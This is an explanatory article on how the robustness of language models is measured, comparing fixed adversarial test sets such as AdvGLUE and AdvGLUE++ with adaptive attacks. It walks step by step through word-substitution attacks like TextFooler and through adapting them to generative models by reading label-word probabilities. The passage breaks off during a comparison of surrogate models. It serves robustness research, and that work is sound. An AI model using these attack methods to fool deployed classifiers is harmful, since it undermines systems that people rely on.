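# Fixed adversarial test sets and adaptive attacks as measures of language-model robustness

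## How text classifiers are attacked and how robustness is scored

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer for a human reader stays the same. In text, the alteration may be as small as one synonym or one misspelt word. Researchers use these examples to measure a model's robustness, meaning how well its accuracy holds up under deliberate attack.

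Researchers can measure a text classifier's robustness in two ways. With a fixed test set, they collect adversarial examples once and give them unchanged to every model. With an adaptive attack, they search afresh for alterations that fool a particular model, adjusting the search to any defence it has. Fixed sets take little work to use and test every model on the same examples. But many of the stored examples came from attacks on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, and on its close relatives, and researchers disagree about how much such examples can show about later models. Some hold that a collection remains a sound test if people have checked it by hand, some that it needs rebuilding against newer models, and some that only an attack on the model itself measures its robustness.

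### Five tasks and two kinds of model

Most of the evidence comes from text classification, in which a model reads a text and picks one label from a short list. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English language tasks into one benchmark, and five of them recur throughout robustness research. The examples below, some shortened, are from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 language model.

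| Task | What the model must decide | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | Fincher "artfully bends technical know-how to the service of psychological insight" | positive |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | A question about desirable attributes in ancient Rome; a question about joining an IT company | not duplicate |
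| MNLI | Does a first sentence entail a second, contradict it, or neither? | A speaker recalls the St. Louis Cardinals as mostly a losing team; "The St. Louis Cardinals have always won." | contradiction |
| QNLI | Does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | "Where did Jebe die?"; "Jebe died on the road back to Samarkand" | entailment (it does) |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another, yes or no? | Some 3,000 people in Slovenia declared themselves ethnic Italians; "Slovenia has 3,000 inhabitants." | not entailment |

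The usual score is accuracy, the share of right answers. Because 63% of the pairs in QQP are not duplicates, a model that always answered "not duplicate" would score 63% accuracy. The benchmark therefore adds a second measure for QQP, F1, which balances false alarms against missed duplicates.

Most of the stored examples were made using BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018, *BERT*) trained the model on books and Wikipedia by hiding some of the words and having it predict them from the context on both sides. To turn it into a classifier, a researcher adds one output layer and fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of a single task. The resulting classifier can do only that task, and it returns a probability for each label for every input.

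Generative language models, such as the GPT family, read from left to right and write text. They need no extra layer to classify text because the user can describe the task in words. In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked the chatbot to classify a sentence as positive or negative and to answer with just one word. They still had to process some of the generative models' outputs by hand. A one-word reply also doesn't give an attacker the confidence score that a BERT classifier outputs, and the attack described next depends on that score.

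### A word-substitution attack, step by step

The best-known attack of this type is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, one at a time, until the prediction changes. Suppose a classifier reads the sentence "A moving film with a clever script" and gives the correct label, positive, a probability of 0.94. All probabilities in this example are invented.

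The attack first finds out which words matter. It deletes each word in turn, queries the classifier again, and records the fall in the probability of the correct label:

importance of a word = P(correct label, full sentence) − P(correct label, sentence without the word)

Deleting "clever" lowers the probability to 0.62, so the word gets an importance of 0.32. Deleting "moving" lowers it to 0.70, for an importance of 0.24. "Script" and "film" score only 0.04 and 0.02. If deleting a word had flipped the prediction by itself, the word's score would also include the rise in the new label's probability. The attack then removes function words such as "a" and "with" from the list and starts with "clever".

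For each word, the attack looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms, using word vectors tuned to place synonyms close together. It discards candidates with the wrong part of speech and substitutes each remaining one into the sentence. A separate model then scores how close the new sentence is in meaning to the original, and only sentences that score above a threshold go to the classifier.

| Word under attack | Candidate | Result of the checks | P(positive), invented |
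|---|---|---|---|
| clever | cleverness | wrong part of speech | not tried |
| clever | crafty | meaning too far off | not tried |
| clever | smart | passes | 0.85 |
| clever | shrewd | passes | 0.69 |
| moving | shifting | meaning too far off | not tried |
| moving | touching | passes | 0.58 |
| moving | stirring | passes | 0.41 |

No replacement for "clever" flips the prediction, so the attack keeps the most damaging one, "shrewd", and moves on to "moving". Replacing that with "stirring" lowers the probability of "positive" below one half, and the prediction becomes "negative". The attack stops and returns "A stirring film with a shrewd script", which any human reader would still take for praise. If several candidates had flipped the prediction, the attack would have kept the one closest in meaning to the original. The search took twelve queries: one for the original sentence, seven for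 the deletions and four for the candidates.

Jin and colleagues ran the method on a BERT classifier for short film reviews averaging 20 words. It cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, using about 166 queries per review and changing roughly one word in six. Most of that drop comes from the ranking. When they picked the words at random and kept the rest of the method the same, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

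The checks on whether meaning is preserved are rougher. Human judges gave altered film reviews the same label as the originals in 92% of cases, and did so for altered sentence pairs from an inference task in 85%. Some swaps that look harmless change the correct answer. The premise "a kid with a red hat is running" implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", so a model that changes its answer when "girl" replaces "kid" has not made a mistake.

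*TextAttack* (2020), a software library for running attacks on text models, splits every attack into four parts: a goal (usually a wrong label), a set of constraints on what counts as a valid alteration, a transformation that proposes alterations, and a search method that chooses among them. The constraints can matter more than the search. TextFooler had a higher success rate than an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm, but *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) ran both search methods under the same constraints and traced the advantage to TextFooler's more lenient constraints. A success rate therefore means little unless one knows the allowed changes, which are the rewrites that the attacker treats as keeping the meaning and the label.

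### Changes to words and changes to sentences

Attacks can also make changes other than replacing words with synonyms. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) divides the automatic attacks used for AdvGLUE, a fixed test set built on the five tasks above, into word-level and sentence-level methods.

Word-level attacks change individual words in a text. Besides swapping synonyms, they introduce typos, such as changing "foolish" to "fo01ish" or splitting "huge" into "hu ge". Some use BERT to propose replacements that fit the context. The result reads more smoothly, but a word that fits perfectly can still mean the opposite of the one it replaces.

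Sentence-level attacks change a sentence's structure or add material. A paraphrasing model may recast the sentence in a different syntactic form. Cruder methods append irrelevant text, such as "and true is true" or a random web link. In one QNLI case, adding a link after a question about the population of the Dutch Republic made the attacked models classify a sentence as containing the answer when it did not. Such an addition would not mislead a human reader, so the original label remains correct, whereas replacing a word with a synonym can change the correct label.

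A model may be robust to one set of allowed changes and vulnerable to another. *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers against five word- and character-level attacks and against paraphrases written by GPT-3.5, and the classifiers withstood the paraphrases.

### Worst-case accuracy

Once somebody has settled on the allowed changes, robustness has an exact definition. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give every word in a text a list of permitted substitutes, with the word itself on the list. The allowed versions of the text are all the combinations. A model is robust on that text if it classifies every one of them correctly, and worst-case accuracy (they call it robust accuracy) is the share of texts on which it does so:

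worst-case accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ min over x′ in B(xᵢ) of 1[f(x′) = yᵢ]

Here N is the number of texts, xᵢ is a text and yᵢ its correct label, B(xᵢ) is the set of its allowed versions, and f(x′) is the model's answer to version x′. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the minimum over all allowed versions, a review counts as zero if the model is right on 999 versions and wrong on one.

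Clean accuracy, the ordinary score on unaltered texts, is the same formula without the minimum:

clean accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Since the unaltered text is itself an allowed version, worst-case accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can compute worst-case accuracy by trying every combination of word substitutions. With eight substitutes for each of ten words, a single sentence has 9¹⁰ versions, about 3.5 billion. For the full-length film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median was 10³¹. They therefore computed upper and lower bounds instead. For the upper bound, they ran a genetic algorithm that repeatedly changes and recombines a population of altered reviews in search of errors. The accuracy that remains after this search is an upper bound because the search may have missed a combination that would have caused an error. For the lower bound, they used a method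 that carries ranges of possible values through the network and certifies some reviews as safe against every combination.

For one network that they trained with the certification method, the upper and lower limits on worst-case accuracy were 75.0% and 74.2%, so the true figure is known almost exactly. For a network of the same design that they trained on extra, randomly altered reviews, the limits were 35.2% and 0.3%, and the true figure could lie anywhere between them. The worst-case accuracy of BERT-type models is usually at least as uncertain as the second network's, because this kind of certification is hard to adapt to their architecture, as Wang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial GLUE*. That leaves only an upper limit, which comes from whatever attack the researchers could run. Stored examples made against other models give an even looser upper limit.

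### Scores that researchers report

On a fixed test set the score is simple. With M stored examples aⱼ and their correct labels yⱼ:

accuracy on the set = (1/M) · Σⱼ 1[f(aⱼ) = yⱼ]

Papers often also call accuracy on a fixed adversarial test set "robust accuracy", so it is easily confused with worst-case accuracy. The fixed-set score doesn't take a minimum over the possible versions of each text, because each stored example is a single version chosen before the test began.

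Many papers also report the performance drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the adversarial set. *Adversarial GLUE* reports that the average score of ELECTRA, a successor to BERT, falls from 93.16 on the ordinary tasks to 41.69 on the stored adversarial examples, a drop of 51.47 points. The larger version of BERT falls from 85.76 to 33.68, a drop of 52.08. The drops are nearly equal, but ELECTRA scores eight points higher on the adversarial examples, so papers should always report both scores along with the drop. The drop also compares different sets of sentences, because the stored examples derive from only a small part of the ordinary ones and some have no unaltered original.

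For an attack on a particular model the usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model errs. Here papers follow two conventions. One counts only inputs that the model answered correctly before the attack. The other counts all inputs, including those the model had wrong anyway. Two invented models, each with 100 inputs, show how much this matters:

| | Model A | Model B |
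|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 90 | 60 |
| Of these, wrong after the attack | 45 | 24 |
| Correct after the attack | 45 | 36 |
| Success rate, counting inputs first answered correctly | 45/90 = 50% | 24/60 = 40% |
| Success rate, counting all inputs | 55/100 = 55% | 64/100 = 64% |

On the first convention B is the more robust model, and on the second A is. Neither is a miscalculation. The first isolates the damage done by the attack, and it favours a weak model that gets only the easy inputs right to begin with. The second is simply the error rate after the attack. In terms of the accuracies:

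success rate (inputs first answered correctly) = (clean accuracy − accuracy after attack) / clean accuracy

success rate (all inputs) = 1 − accuracy after attack

It is not always clear which of the two formulas a paper has used. Jin and colleagues describe their rate as wrong predictions divided by all adversarial examples. But for one inference model whose accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, they report 95.8%, which matches the first formula; the second would give 96.5%. The ChatGPT study has the opposite mismatch. Wang and colleagues print a formula that refers to inputs first answered correctly, but their figures match plain error rates over all the stored examples. ChatGPT's 18.0% on QQP is 14 errors in 78, and its 24.7% on RTE is 20 in 81. The phrase "attack success rate" also slightly overstates what that experiment measured, since nobody had attacked ChatGPT and the figure is simply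 its error rate on stored questions.

### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much access they need. An attacker with access to the model's weights (white-box access) can directly compute how sensitive the output is to each word instead of deleting words one by one. An attacker with only query access (black-box access) submits texts and reads the outputs. TextFooler works this way, though it needs the probabilities as well as the labels.

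An attacker who cannot query a model can only attack a different one and hope that the result carries over. The substitute model is called the surrogate, the model under test is the target, and transfer is the success of the surrogate's adversarial examples on the target. Sourati and colleagues call this the static setting and contrast it with a "targeted" one, in which the attack runs against the tested model itself. (Elsewhere, a targeted attack usually means one that aims at a particular wrong label.) They score the static setting by accuracy and the targeted setting by attack success rate, so comparing the two sets of results requires a conversion.

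Adversarial examples made against one model often fail to fool another. Jin and colleagues gave BERT film reviews that TextFooler had altered until an older type of network misclassified them. BERT got 90.2% right, close to its 90.9% on ordinary reviews, although a direct attack reduced its accuracy to 13.6%. Transfer was stronger on the inference task, where BERT correctly answered 67.7% of the examples made against another model. A common remedy is to keep only examples that fool several surrogate models, in the hope that these exploit a weakness many models share. Sourati and colleagues did this with BERT and two related models. In one experiment they collected 800 successful alterations against each model, but only 347 of the original texts had alterations that fooled all three.

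A fixed adversarial test set is a saved transfer attack. Its makers searched for inputs that caused errors in the models they had at the time and kept the ones that worked. A newer model that scores well on these examples may be robust, or it may have weaknesses that the makers did not search for.

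## The case for a fixed, human-checked test set

In 2021 researchers had no common test of how well language models withstood adversarial text. One team would report accuracy on questions people had written to mislead models, and another would report accuracy under the TextFooler attack, so nobody could compare their results. Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE to test every model on the same altered texts, with labels that human readers had confirmed.

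### One set of questions for every model

A fixed test set gives every model the same questions, so no model can score higher because it got easier ones. An adaptive attack searches for different questions to use against each model, so one model may score lower only because the search went better against it. *Dynabench* (2021) criticizes fixed sets and introduced a platform on which people keep writing new questions to fool the latest models, but it still credits ordinary benchmarks with encouraging "apples-to-apples model comparisons".

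A fixed set also lets its makers check the labels thoroughly. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that test examples need reliably correct labels. The simplest way to get them is to collect several people's judgements of each example and drop the ambiguous ones. Bowman and Dahl optimistically estimate that ten judgements on each of 500,000 examples would cost over $1 million. The makers of a fixed set pay for this once, but an attack produces new texts for every model, and people would have to read them each time before anyone could trust the result.

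A fixed test set also takes little compute to run, because the model answers each stored example once, whereas an attack such as TextFooler queries it many times for each text. Anyone can repeat the test years later on the same examples and compare the new score with the old ones.

The set does have to be large enough. Bowman and Dahl reckon that a few thousand difficult examples will reveal an improvement from 80% to 81%. AdvGLUE has 4,978 test examples, but its headline score is a plain average over five tasks, and one of them, RTE, has only 304. For a model that gets half of those right, the 95% margin of error on RTE is

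1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 304) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 points either way. RTE alone therefore puts more than a point of uncertainty into the average.

The last argument is that a model that fails on a valid example, such as by calling a plainly favourable review negative, has made a real mistake, whichever model the attacker originally had in mind. We learn much less from a correct answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes testing models on small hand-made changes to existing examples, and concedes that such sets "only have negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model goes wrong near a given example, but passing doesn't confirm that it is right everywhere nearby, because nobody can label every nearby text. The paper notes that adversarial test sets have the same limit.

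### Mislabelled output from attack toolkits

A wrong answer is a real failure only if the stored label is correct. Wang and colleagues see label correctness as the advantage of a dataset over an attack toolkit such as TextAttack. If an alteration changes the correct answer, the toolkit still scores the model against the old label, which makes the model look less robust than it is.

As evidence, Wang and colleagues cite a validity rate of 65.5%, meaning that over a third of the altered sentences had the wrong label. That figure comes from *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), which tested three attacks on each of two models, all on short film reviews, and had people judge samples of 200 altered sentences. It is the lowest of the six rates, and the other five ran from 66.5% to 74.5%. Annotators agreed with the stored label on only 90% of the unaltered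 sentences, so some of the shortfall comes from reviews that were already ambiguous.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine word-substitution attacks from TextAttack, at default settings, against sentiment classifiers and showed the results to 378 people. Participants disagreed with the stored label on 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the originals, but the results varied widely by attack. They agreed with the label only 55% of the time for BAE and CLARE, which is close to chance, and 86% of the time for TextFooler, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 89% for unaltered texts. The complaint about toolkits therefore holds on average, but not for some of the attacks they contain.

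A toolkit user could also tighten the constraints instead of hiring annotators. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* did this for TextFooler, using human judgements to set stricter similarity thresholds and adding a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell by over 70 percentage points, from above 80% to below 20%. Wang and colleagues instead ran the attacks largely at their published settings and had people remove the bad results.

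### Building AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues started with GLUE's development sets, the labelled examples that researchers use to check a model while building it. They took all of SST-2 and RTE and sampled 1,000 cases from each of the larger sets. They then altered these texts with ten automatic methods and added examples from four collections that people had written or built from templates. The table lists all 14 sources and the number of test examples kept from each.

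| Level | Method | What it does | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | TextBugger | Introduces typos | 933 |
| Word | TextFooler | Swaps in near-synonyms found with word vectors | 431 |
| Word | BERT-ATTACK | Swaps in words that BERT proposes for the context | 324 |
| Word | SememePSO | Swaps in words with related meanings from a knowledge base | 496 |
| Word | CompAttack | Combines the other word-level changes, with access to the model's weights | 362 |
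| Sentence | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | Rephrase or restructure the sentence | 672 |
| Sentence | StressTest, CheckList | Append irrelevant statements, links or user names | 1,013 |
| Written by people | CheckList | Tests negation and the order of events | 303 |
| Written by people | StressTest | Tests reasoning about numbers | 194 |
| Written by people | ANLI | Uses sentences that people wrote to fool a model | 193 |
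| Written by people | AdvSQuAD | Offers a sentence that only resembles an answer | 57 |

CheckList and StressTest appear twice because each supplied both irrelevant additions and question templates. The alterations can be as small as one letter. In one CompAttack example, changing "bubble" to "bybble" in a sentence praising a film flips the prediction from positive to negative. An AdvSQuAD example pairs a question about the day the Super Bowl took place with the date of the "Champ Bowl", which doesn't answer it.

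AdvGLUE borrowed part of its design from ANLI. To build ANLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people to fool a model by hand. Each writer received a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence to fit that label. After every attempt, the writer saw the probability that the model gave each label. Writers could try up to five times per passage in the first round and ten times in later rounds. When a sentence fooled the model, two other people checked its label, and a third settled disagreements. Only sentences that fooled the model and passed this check could enter the test sets.

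In the first round, the writers worked against BERT and made an average of 3.4 attempts per passage. For the second, Nie and colleagues switched to RoBERTa, a BERT-type model pre-trained on more data, and added the first round's sentences to its training. They also trained several copies from different random seeds and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The average rose to 6.4 attempts. The third round used a stronger group of RoBERTa models and added passages from news, fiction, speeches and how-to guides.

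Wang and colleagues used the same kinds of model as surrogates for their automatic attacks: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas, all fine-tuned on GLUE. The altered texts then had to pass three filters:

1. An example made against one surrogate also had to fool the other two.
2. A word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words, which allows three changes in a 20-word review. For sentence-level attacks, Wang and colleagues kept the examples that an automatic measure rated closest in meaning to the original.
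3. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example. At least four had to agree, and their majority label had to match the original one. To qualify for this work, people first had to get 85% of a set of practice questions right. Of the 100 who tried on each task, between 33 and 70 did.

Of every 100 word-level alterations that had fooled a surrogate on SST-2, the transfer filter removed about 62 because they failed to fool the other two surrogates. Another 16 changed too many words, and crowd workers rejected 12 more, which left about ten.

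About a third of the test examples (1,760 of 4,978) did not go through the filters. These were the examples with irrelevant additions, which Wang and colleagues considered valid by definition, and the human-written examples, which people had already vetted. The transfer rule applies only to the other 3,218.

Finally, Wang and colleagues published 738 examples for practice and kept the test set hidden. Developers upload a model to a server, which runs the test and returns scores for each type of attack. Because developers never see the test questions, they can't train on them.

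### The 2021 scores

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six models on GLUE's training data and tested them on both benchmarks.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 |

These figures are dated, but they show that a fixed set can separate models with similar scores on a standard benchmark. The five newer models scored within three points of one another on GLUE, but their AdvGLUE scores span 19 points, and ELECTRA, which had the best GLUE score, came last among them. BERT scored below random guessing on every AdvGLUE task, which is less surprising given that most of the examples were included only if they fooled a BERT model.

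AdvGLUE also let researchers compare training methods meant to make models robust. They could not compare these methods using the original papers, which had used different attacks and datasets. On AdvGLUE, SMART raised RoBERTa's score from 50.21 to 53.71, FreeLB barely changed it, at 50.47, and InfoBERT lowered it to 46.04. But SMART lowered BERT's score, to 30.29.

### ELECTRA and the claim of shared weaknesses

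Bowman and Dahl object to building a test set from examples that some model got wrong. A new model can score well on such a set without being better than the old one, just by making different errors, because the set leaves out the questions the old model got right.

Wang and colleagues respond with results from ELECTRA, which wasn't one of the surrogates and was pre-trained on different data from theirs. If the examples merely exploited quirks of BERT and RoBERTa, ELECTRA should have handled them better than RoBERTa did, but it scored 8.5 points lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that the examples expose weaknesses shared "across models of different architectures".

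However, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, kept BERT's architecture and most of its settings, and mainly changed the training task. ELECTRA learns to spot words that a small second model has swapped in, while BERT learns to fill in hidden words. The large version of ELECTRA learned from ten times as much text as BERT, but that text included BERT's. All six models in the comparison also learned the five tasks from the same GLUE examples, so they may have picked up the same misleading patterns.

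How closely two models are related affects how well attacks transfer between them. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, altered news items until one classifier mislabelled them, then tested other classifiers on the altered items. Models of the BERT family (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) erred on 40% of the examples made against that family, but on only 17% to 19% of those made against older types of network. Some weaknesses cross architectures, since examples made against the BERT family fooled the older networks about 35% of the time. But high transfer to ELECTRA is to be expected because it is so close to BERT, and it is little evidence about models of another kind.

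ELECTRA's low average also comes from just two of the five tasks. (The MNLI figures average its two test sets, and the QQP figures average accuracy and F1.)

| Task | ELECTRA | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| QQP | 51.9 | 49.5 |
| QNLI | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| MNLI | 17.4 | 45.2 |
| RTE | 23.0 | 45.4 |

On the first three tasks ELECTRA equals or beats RoBERTa. On RTE, where the answer is yes or no, it got only 23% right, so reversing every answer would have scored 77%. The examples for RTE and MNLI may have been unusually difficult for ELECTRA, or something may have gone wrong in the runs. Clark and colleagues warn that accuracy on small datasets can vary substantially with the random seed, so they report the median of ten runs. Wang and colleagues report one figure per test. An unlucky seed might explain the RTE result, since RTE has only 2,490 training examples, but it is unlikely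 to explain the result on MNLI, which has 392,702.

The RoBERTa in this comparison is a second copy that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned from a different random seed than the surrogate. The surrogate got every filtered example wrong, as the transfer rule requires. The second copy got between 50% and 60% of them right, depending on the type of attack. Guessing would get about 47%, because four of the five tasks have only two possible answers. So the examples still push a fresh copy most of the way down to guessing, but many of the surrogate's particular errors disappeared when only the seed changed.

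ANLI's results fit Bowman and Dahl's worry better than the reply to it. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on the sentences people wrote to fool BERT. On the two rounds written to fool RoBERTa, its lead was under one point. Nie and colleagues took results like these to mean that the models of the time had different weaknesses.

T5 is a better test of the claim than ELECTRA, because its design is further from BERT's and it writes its answers as text. Its score dropped from 90.39 to 56.82, so some of the weakness seems to be shared. But it beat the retrained RoBERTa on all six types of filtered attack, and it too had learned the tasks from GLUE's training data. Wang and colleagues did not test large generative models that work from a few examples without fine-tuning, leaving that to future work.

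## The case for rebuilding the test set against newer models

By 2023, large generative models were doing well on AdvGLUE. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a broad study of the trustworthiness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested both models on it. GPT-4 got 78.18% of the test examples right, compared with 65.77% for the best entry on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard. On the duplicate-question task, QQP, GPT-4 scored 92.18% on the altered questions and 91.87% on unaltered ones, so the alterations no longer had any visible effect on that task.

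A good GPT-4 score on AdvGLUE could mean either that GPT-4 is hard to fool or that the examples exploit weaknesses of BERT that GPT-4 doesn't share. Supporters of rebuilding want new examples made against models that work more like GPT-4. These would still form a fixed set, so every model would answer the same questions and the test would stay cheap. Wang and colleagues' rebuilt set, AdvGLUE++, has 42,017 texts, more than eight times as many as AdvGLUE's test set, and running all of them through GPT-4 cost about $146.

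### Three new surrogates

Wang and colleagues started with the same material as AdvGLUE but attacked three open models instead of BERT and RoBERTa.

- Alpaca-7B is a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B that its developers fine-tuned on instructions and answers collected from GPT-3.5.
- Vicuna-13B is a version of LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations that users had posted to the website ShareGPT.
- StableVicuna-13B is Vicuna after further training on human feedback about its answers.

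All three surrogate models are derived from LLaMA, and Alpaca was trained partly to imitate GPT-3.5, one of the two models under test. Attacks transfer better between related models, so these surrogates were a sensible choice for attacking GPT-3.5, but they provide weaker evidence about the robustness of a model with a different ancestry.

The attacks were five of the word-level methods from AdvGLUE: TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO and SemAttack. SemAttack replaces CompAttack, which the AdvGLUE paper used, and both need the model's weights. Wang and colleagues left out the sentence-level attacks and the human-written examples.

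### From output scores to label words

The old attacks could not run on these models unchanged, because they rely on the score that a BERT classifier outputs for each label. Alpaca has no output layer for labels. It reads a prompt and computes a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the classifier's scores with the probabilities of the label words. In a search like TextFooler's, the new objective works as follows:

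1. The attacker puts the sentence into a fixed task description, which for SST-2 asks the model to answer with exactly "positive" or "negative".
2. The model computes its probabilities for the first piece of the answer. The attacker reads off the values for "positive" and "negative" and ignores everything else the model could have written. If a label word spans several pieces, its probability is the product of the probabilities of the pieces, each given those before it.
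3. The attacker changes one word of the sentence, leaves the task description alone, and reads the two values again.
4. The attacker keeps the changes that help the wrong label most and stops when it overtakes the correct one.

In symbols, the search looks for an allowed version x′ of the text such that

P(wrong label word | task description, x′) > P(correct label word | task description, x′)

For the earlier example, "A moving film with a clever script", the model might give "positive" a probability of 0.71 and "negative" 0.12 (all numbers here are invented). The other 0.17 goes to replies such as "neutral" or "The sentence". Changing "clever" to "shrewd" moves the two values to 0.52 and 0.27, and then changing "moving" to "stirring" moves them to 0.33 and 0.41. The attack has succeeded because "negative" is now more likely than "positive", even though its probability is still below one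 half. In a two-label BERT classifier, the more likely label cannot fall below one half, because the two probabilities have to add up to one.

Besides reading a model's probabilities, SemAttack works backwards through the network to calculate how each possible change of wording would affect them. That requires the model's weights, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked the open models, saved the resulting examples and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on them, which makes AdvGLUE++ a transfer test, like AdvGLUE.

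### GPT-4's scores on the old and new sets

The table shows accuracy in percent, with a separate column for the texts made against each surrogate. MNLI-mm is MNLI's second test set, with texts from genres not found in the training data.

| Task | AdvGLUE | Made against Alpaca | Made against Vicuna | Made against StableVicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69.92 | 77.17 | 84.56 | 78.58 |
| QQP | 92.18 | 23.14 | 68.76 | 51.02 |
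| MNLI | 69.97 | 65.74 | 47.43 | 71.39 |
| MNLI-mm | 68.03 | 61.71 | 31.47 | 61.88 |
| QNLI | 80.16 | 57.51 | 76.40 | 65.43 |
| RTE | 88.81 | 48.58 | 45.32 | 51.79 |
| **GPT-4, average** | 78.18 | 55.64 | 58.99 | 63.34 |
| **GPT-3.5, average** | 67.37 | 49.23 | 50.42 | 59.73 |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both do much worse on every rebuilt collection. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two models remain vulnerable to strong attacks despite their good results on AdvGLUE, and that examples built against Alpaca transfer best.

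The claim that Alpaca's examples transfer best depends on a single task, QQP. GPT-4's average score is 22.5 points lower on the Alpaca texts than on AdvGLUE, and QQP accounts for 11.5 of those points. Without QQP, GPT-4 averages 75.4 on AdvGLUE, 62.1 on the Alpaca texts, 57.0 on the Vicuna texts and 65.8 on the StableVicuna texts. It still does worse on all three sets than on AdvGLUE, but the Vicuna texts are now the hardest. They are also the hardest for GPT-3.5 without QQP, which averages 46.4 on them and 54.1 on the Alpaca texts.

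The QQP scores are also well below chance. The task has two possible answers, so random guessing would get about half right, but GPT-4 scored 23.14% and GPT-3.5 scored 24.62%. Both models may share a serious weakness, or the new wording may have changed whether the two questions match, in which case the models were often right and the stored labels wrong.

On SST-2, rebuilding made the test easier, so a newer surrogate evidently doesn't guarantee harder examples. GPT-4 scores between 7 and 15 points higher on the new film reviews than on AdvGLUE's, and GPT-3.5 also scores higher on all three collections.

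Closely related surrogates can also produce very different tests. StableVicuna is Vicuna with extra training, but GPT-4 correctly classifies 61.88% of the MNLI-mm texts made against StableVicuna and 31.47% of those made against Vicuna. GPT-4's score on that task would therefore depend heavily on which of the two was used to rebuild the set.

GPT-4 still leads GPT-3.5 on the rebuilt set, but by less. Its lead is 10.8 points on AdvGLUE and 6.4, 8.6 and 3.6 points on the new collections. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues scored six open models on their adversarial texts. GPT-4 came first overall with 64.04, GPT-3.5 had 56.69, and the open models ranged from 43.98 to 52.16. Vicuna-7B beat GPT-4 by six points on QQP, but all eight models scored between 41% and 53% on that task. Those scores are close to guessing, so the order of the models there means very little.

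### Four texts behind a 100% success rate

*DecodingTrust* reports a 100% attack success rate for BERT-ATTACK on MNLI-mm, with Vicuna as the surrogate and GPT-3.5 as the target. Wang and colleagues include this figure in their summary of findings but don't say how many texts it is based on.

The number of texts behind the 100% success rate can be inferred from the other figures. The collection has 502 MNLI-mm texts made against Vicuna. The five attacks' success rates on the two GPT models are consistent with 13 texts from TextBugger, 17 from TextFooler, 4 from BERT-ATTACK, 11 from SememePSO and 457 from SemAttack. These counts add up to 502 and exactly reproduce both models' overall accuracy on the collection. BERT-ATTACK's 100% is therefore four errors on four texts, and GPT-4 got two of the same four wrong. If the true rate were only 40%, four errors on four texts would still occur about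 once in 40 tries (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026).

Those four texts also affect the summary figures. Wang and colleagues averaged six equally weighted task results to get BERT-ATTACK's overall success rate of 62.71% against GPT-3.5 with Vicuna's texts. Without the MNLI-mm result, the average is 55.3%.

Another figure from the summary is based on more texts. The texts SemAttack generated against Alpaca fooled GPT-4 on QQP 89.2% of the time, or 347 errors on 389 texts by the same arithmetic. Chance cannot explain that many errors, although wrong labels might.

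Even the large counts overstate the evidence somewhat. The 5,701 QQP texts made against Vicuna come from 1,000 source pairs, so each pair appears in at least 5.7 versions on average, and a model that fails on one version may also fail on others. The attacks also contributed very different numbers of texts. SemAttack supplied 457 of the 502 texts just discussed (91%), so GPT-4's 31.47% there is essentially its score against that one attack.

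### Old and new surrogates compared

AdvGLUE++ changed at least two things besides the surrogates, so it can't establish whether newer surrogates make a better test.

The different mix of attacks can't explain why scores are lower on AdvGLUE++ than on AdvGLUE. AdvGLUE++ contains only word-level changes, but Wang and colleagues report results by attack, so the same five methods can be compared on both sets. GPT-4 erred on about 20% of AdvGLUE's word-level examples and on 35% to 47% of those in AdvGLUE++, depending on the surrogate model.

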